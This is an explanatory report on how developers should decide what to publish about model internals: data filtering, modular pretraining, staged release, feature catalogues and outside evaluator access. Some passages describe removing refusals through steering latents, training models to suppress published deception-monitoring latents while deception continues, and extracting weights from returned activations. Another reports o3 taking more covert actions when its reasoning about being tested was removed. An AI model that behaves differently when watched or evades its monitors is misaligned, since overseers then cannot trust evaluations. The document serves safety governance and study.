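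A worst-case test is also limited by the training methods available when it is run. The published weights will still be available when someone invents a better method, so a developer should leave a margin between the measured result and the level it considers unacceptable.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also remove hazardous text from the training data, so that the model never learns what an adversary would want from it. Tse and colleagues call this one of the most durable defences available. They cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later training on the hazardous material far better than models with safeguards added afterwards, and filtering did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

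Filtering information out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using it if a search tool or the user supplies it. Researchers also don't know exactly which texts produce which abilities. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. In biology, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. A comparison of two different models is weak evidence, but it suggests that halving the amount of ordinary biology text has little effect.

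For interpretability there is a further drawback. Nobody can study how a model represents dangerous knowledge if it doesn't have any.

A developer may also want to keep the full version for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. With filtering, that means training two models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describe a way to get both from one training run. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

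h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

where E_core is the ordinary MLP, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

Training works like this:

1. On ordinary text, the core learns as usual. Now and then the program also switches on a random module, so that the core gets used to working with or without it.
2. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the result, but the core does so only some of the time.
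3. Before release, the developer deletes the virology module.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the paper's main experiment, the core was frozen only about half the time, so the core could still learn some virology.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio, which compares each model with an ordinary one trained on everything. If deleting a module leaves the model predicting virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training, the ratio is 0.60. A lower ratio is better for subjects the developer wants to remove, but it won't reach zero, because general knowledge of English helps a model predict any text.

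| What they measured | Separate filtered models | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Children's stories on general topics | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Story topics they kept | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| One story topic they removed, about deadlines | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Sensitive subjects they removed, with half the training data unlabelled | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The last row is the most relevant to a real developer, who won't have a correct label for every document. Filtering leaves unlabelled virology text in the training data, so the model learns from it. GRAM trains all the modules on unlabelled text, and the virology module seems to absorb most of the virology because it already specialises in it.

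That experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With complete labels, GRAM did about as well as filtering, and both resisted an attempt to train the missing knowledge back in. But the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens of text, roughly an eightieth of what the training data contained on each subject, whereas OpenAI imagined an adversary with millions of dollars. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

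Roland and colleagues also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, and found that removal and resistance to retraining both improved with size. Resistance improved partly because the attacker's text stayed the same while the training data grew. The ratios are also relative, and they acknowledge in their summary that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms.

AE Studio made stronger claims in its press release, where its chief executive said the released model "behaved as if it never learned that information" (AE Studio, 2026). There was no released product, only research models, and the tests measured how well they predicted text rather than whether they could carry out dangerous tasks. Nobody knows yet whether the separation survives the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Some sensitive knowledge may also overlap too much with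 useful knowledge for any method to separate them. Anthropic says it hasn't used GRAM in any of its products and may never do so.

### Releasing in stages

Publishing a model's weights can't be reversed, so a developer that is unsure can postpone it. Tse and colleagues present Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 as a good example of this, in a framework that Z.AI helped to write. By their account, Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework recommends withholding the weights altogether if a model crosses a red line, such as those for biological threats or cyberattacks. For models with tolerable but significant risks, it suggests options such as structured access, which lets approved researchers run experiments without receiving the weights.

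If a tester finds a serious problem while the model is available only through an API, the developer can withdraw the model, retrain it and start again. Once the weights are public, the developer can only warn people and publish a better version.

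## Deciding how much of a model's internals to publish

A developer that has decided what to do with its weights must also decide whether to publish dictionaries and catalogues. If the weights are public, a dictionary mainly saves downloaders time and money, because they could work out nearly everything in it themselves. The savings depend on the model. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dictionary for one layer of Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours on one GPU, and labelling its 73,728 latents would cost about $64 at the lowest of EleutherAI's 2024 prices. Withholding a dictionary like that would stop hardly anyone. But few outsiders could have built a suite as large as Gemma Scope 2, so publishing it made a real difference to what people can do with Gemma.

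If a model's weights are closed, a catalogue of its features may be all that most people see. Anthropic's 2024 feature browser for Claude 3 Sonnet showed selected features with texts that activated them. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) lists some neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, including Alcatraz Island, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*. A reader can judge whether the labels fit the examples and look for similar features in an open model, but can't rerun the experiments. Anthropic still publishes such findings. One of its 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany new models, covers features for "transgressive action" and the internal representations behind destructive behaviour.

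### Harmful edits

The Axios article ends with a warning that the same controls that make a model safer could make it more harmful in the wrong hands. Vetter and colleagues' persona experiments come closest to measuring this risk. About a fifth of the latents they picked by label could make a well-behaved model misbehave, compared with almost none of those picked at random, so the labels made a harmful edit easier to find.

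The usual reply is that people can already make such edits without a dictionary. In AxBench, both a written instruction and a simple difference between average activations beat labelled latents at steering. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a way to find directions that control traits such as flattering users or making up facts, also without a dictionary. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the safeguards away. For small open models this reply seems right. Someone who wants dangerous instructions needs a model that contains the necessary knowledge and doesn't refuse to give it, and a persona latent helps only with getting past refusals, which is the easier part.

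Nobody seems to have given one group a feature dictionary and another group only the weights, then compared how long each took to produce a harmful edit. Without such an experiment, any estimate of how much time the dictionary saves is a guess.

Defenders can also use the same latents. Arditi and Chen made fine-tuned models much less misaligned by removing ten of these latents. But on an open model, defenders can protect only the copies they run, which doesn't stop an attacker from using their own copy.

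### Faster capability research

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, discuss a different worry, that understanding networks helps people build more powerful ones. They say a study might directly show how to improve a network or inspire someone else's improvement. Interpretability tools might also let developers try more ideas by showing them sooner whether a change has worked.

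They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. For the second route, they knew of two capabilities papers that cited Anthropic's work on induction heads (attention heads that continue repeated patterns) as a core motivation. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* looks at H3, a language-model design whose computing needs grow more slowly than attention's as texts get longer. The H3 paper sketches a two-layer attention model that solves a recall task, an idea H3's designers took from the induction-heads work. The case study concludes that H3 and a related design, Hyena, will probably not bring advanced AI much closer. According to a comment on the case study, H3 was one of the reasons for writing the 2023 essay.

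There is now more evidence for the third route. The Qwen team used its own dictionary to change how it trained models, with some gains in quality. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that years of studying attention, including its outlier values, have led to many fundamental improvements, though much of that work was informal analysis and had little to do with dictionaries.

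People disagree most about what happens if interpretability gets much better. One contributor to the 2023 discussion argued that interpretability had been harmless only because it didn't work very well, and that anyone who understood a network well enough to align it could also improve it. If so, a long run of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next big one will be harmless. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise expect a few findings to account for most of the effect, good or bad.

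Others replied that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publishing helps the smaller field more. Secrecy also slows down tools that improve through use and complaints by thousands of people. Neel Nanda took a middle position. He thought researchers should mostly avoid work that would do direct harm if published, and otherwise publish, and that newcomers worry about this far too much. None of this is based on measurements, although two commenters discussed the odds for a bet on whether machine-learning engineers would name an interpretability article among the ten most useful things to read.

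Hobbhahn and Chan consider foundational insights the riskiest to publish, methods such as probing less risky, and new examples of known kinds of findings hardly risky at all. Most entries in a feature catalogue belong in the last group. Knowing which latent fires on the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, probably wouldn't help anyone build a better model.

They also worry that developers might train against published safety tests, a concern that applies more directly to catalogues. Suppose a company monitors its models for deception with a particular set of latents and publishes the list. Someone could then train a model to suppress those latents. The Qwen team has already trained models to keep the activations of certain language latents low, and unwanted language switching fell as well. But deception latents might become less active while the deception continued. This seems a better reason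 for withholding specific entries than the general worry about capabilities.

### Trusting a wrong label

A label can be wrong in ways its example texts don't reveal, so a developer might release a model because a latent wrongly labelled "deception" didn't activate. Studies such as Ma and colleagues' work on reasoning latents measure how often labels are wrong, but not how often a wrong label leads to a bad safety decision. That may still be rare, because few companies appear to base a release on latents alone.

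The risk that wrong labels give false assurance is mostly an argument for publishing more. Outsiders found feature absorption in hundreds of public dictionaries because they could download them. Readers have no way to discover a wrong label in a closed company's catalogue, so the risk is greater there. Publishing test scores and failed examples next to the labels would help with both public and closed dictionaries.

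### Offensive and private text

The Neuron Persona Library, which went online in October 2026, shows how much strange text a catalogue can hold. For each of one model's 442,368 MLP neurons, the library's makers asked the model "Who are you?" twice, once with the neuron's activation pushed up and once with it pushed down. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. Visitors can search the replies or look up any neuron by layer and number. The makers warn that some replies are sexual, hateful, violent or about self-harm, and that the replies don't represent anyone's view.

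Deleting the worst replies would protect visitors but would also remove material that someone studying hateful personas needs. A warning and a filter that hides such replies until the visitor asks for them would be enough. Visitors could also misread the replies. If a model makes a hateful remark when someone pushes one neuron hard, that doesn't show that the neuron stores hatred, because a strong push can simply disrupt the model.

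Private information is a more serious problem, because a content warning doesn't protect a person whose address is on the page. An entry's examples come from whatever text its makers ran through the model. Web pages contain names and phone numbers, and chat logs may contain things people told a chatbot in confidence. The entry for a latent that fires on phone numbers would list them together.

Readers of a feature catalogue can't always tell where its example texts came from. Neuronpedia's entry for latent 115908 in Qwen2.5-7B, from Arditi's persona release, lists its dataset only as "Various". There doesn't seem to be a published count of catalogue entries that contain personal details. A catalogue's makers could estimate it with fairly little effort by running a scanner for personal data over the example texts. The site's operator can delete a passage from the site, but not from copies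 people have already downloaded.

### Experiments without the weights

A developer that won't release its weights can still let approved researchers run experiments on the model's internals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 report by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager for the finding that companies' ordinary APIs are too shallow and inflexible for much outside research. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists what outside researchers may need instead, including activations, attention patterns, fine-tuning and older versions of the model. Developers can offer even the base model through an API without sharing its weights.

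Casper, Ezell and colleagues explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) why text alone gives auditors weak evidence. Auditors can't try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

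Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any computation they choose on the developer's machines but can't copy the weights. They can still do everything else that full access to the weights allows, including interpretability work and fine-tuning. This access doesn't cover training data, source code or the results of internal tests, so auditors have to ask for those separately.

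Returning activations can still give weights away. In its last step, a model multiplies the final residual stream h, after rescaling, by the matrix W_U:

scores = W_U h

If a service returned both h and the score of every token, each prompt would give the user one such equation. If the stream is 2,560 numbers wide, 2,560 prompts with linearly independent values of h would be enough to solve for the whole matrix. A service could avoid this by returning only a few latents' values or summary results. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists the effect of deeper access on theft and misuse as an open question, and here too there are few measurements to go with the sound arguments.

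*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with a model's text outputs, because tests of them work on any design, carry less risk for the developer and show how the system behaves. Anyone can read a dangerous answer, but activations need interpreting, and many of the labels given to them have failed. The paper concludes that access to outputs should be the minimum, with stronger access where an audit needs it.

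One such case is a model that recognises when it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed speculation about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such speculation, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary API doesn't let users edit a model's reasoning this way. Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns activations into words to examine Claude Mythos Preview, and found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%. The model mentioned being tested at a rate of only 0.8%. If the probes were right, anyone reading only the text would have missed most of this awareness. Apollo's business is this kind of testing, so it has an interest in deeper access, but the results support its request.

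Apollo also notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI counts activations and gradients, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a company's own evaluators. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get the same access. For now, their access depends on the company. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has to wait until after release for access to Claude Mythos 5.1, although government researchers had previously received models at several stages of development.

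### What the embedded evaluators may inspect

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic began in October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

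A developer that withholds a model's architecture would reveal part of it by publishing a feature dictionary, because one dimension of an SAE's matrices equals the width of the residual stream. This may be one reason closed developers publish pages about features but not the dictionaries themselves.

The redactions have already limited what the public can check. METR's first report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR writes that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

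OpenAI followed in November with assessments by four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that, depending on the task, these organisations may use model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that work against their developer, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

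Goodfire's task is the only one explicitly about internals. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's staff, and will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), complains that nobody has explained what Goodfire's "deep access" means. Goodfire may well find and fix problems, but the arrangement doesn't promise outsiders a catalogue they could check.

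Critics also say the access falls short of an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Time can also be a constraint. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones, and gave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement it considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

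The table sets these arrangements beside the more public ones.

| Form of access | What people can check | Who can check it | What can leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue without weights, such as the Claude 3 Sonnet browser | Whether labels fit the examples shown | Anyone | Private or offensive examples, and which latents the developer monitors |
| Hosted experiments, such as Neuronpedia's | Labels on new text, and the effects of steering | Anyone, within the site's limits and choice of models | Offensive outputs; for a closed model, also weights if the service returns too many raw numbers |
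| Structured access | Almost anything about the model itself, including fine-tuning | Researchers and auditors whom the developer approves | Trade secrets, and weights if the security fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Checkpoints, code, training data and staff accounts, depending on the agreement | A few people, with the company choosing the organisations | Trade secrets, which is why companies redact reports |
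| Full release of weights | Anything about the finished model, as often as anyone likes | Anyone with the hardware | The weights themselves, permanently |

Embedded evaluators can see more of how a company made its model than someone who downloads open weights can. But other researchers can't repeat their work, so errors are harder to catch.

### A procedure for a laboratory

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions*, a 2024 paper, makes its main recommendation in its title. For a dictionary or catalogue, the procedure could go like this:

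1. If the weights are public, estimate what it would cost a competent outsider to make the same dictionary and labels. If the answer is a few days and a few hundred dollars, publish unless a later step gives a specific reason not to.

2. Search the labels for sensitive subjects and test the strongest candidates by steering. Compare each one with a written prompt, a difference between averages and ordinary fine-tuning. An entry that works no better than these adds little risk. If one works much better, hold it back while outside specialists look at it.

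3. Hold back the exact latents used for monitoring, but show them to auditors, who can check that they work.

4. Scan the example texts for personal details, replace any that come from private conversations and name the datasets. Hide offensive text behind a warning, and give people a way to request removal.

5. Publish the labels' test scores and known failures with the labels.

6. If the work includes a new insight into how to train better models, treat that separately. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest showing such findings to a few trusted people first, since nobody can unpublish them.

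7. If the weights are closed, publish the catalogue anyway and let outside researchers test a sample of its entries. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates access to the model, information about it and the time allowed, and the laboratory should state all three, along with any redactions.

### When an independent researcher finds a sensitive feature

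Suppose a researcher working alone finds a latent in Gemma 3 27B that seems to switch off refusals. The researcher should first run the checks from the section on random and simpler methods, because many striking latents fail them. The researcher can measure refusals on an existing set of test questions without collecting or publishing the harmful answers.

If the latent's effect on refusals holds up under testing, the next step is to compare it with what people can already do. If a simple difference between average activations removes refusals just as well, the finding can be published normally, including the latent's index, which others need to repeat the test. The paper doesn't need to include a ready-made script for producing harmful text.

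If the latent works much better than known methods, or the same recipe works on many models, it's better to tell the developers privately and agree on a publication date. Private disclosure helps less here than it does with software, because Google can't patch the copies of Gemma that people have already downloaded. But Google can still change its next model, and other developers can check theirs. In the meantime, the researcher could publish the overall result and withhold the latent's number and the steering settings. If the dictionary is public and the label is easy to search for, withholding these details delays others only briefly, so a delay of weeks makes more sense than one of years.

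If an example text contains a person's private details, the researcher should report the entry to the catalogue's operator straight away and leave the passage out of any paper, even as an illustration. In less clear cases, Hobbhahn and Chan advise asking someone more experienced before posting, and not worrying much about a first project.
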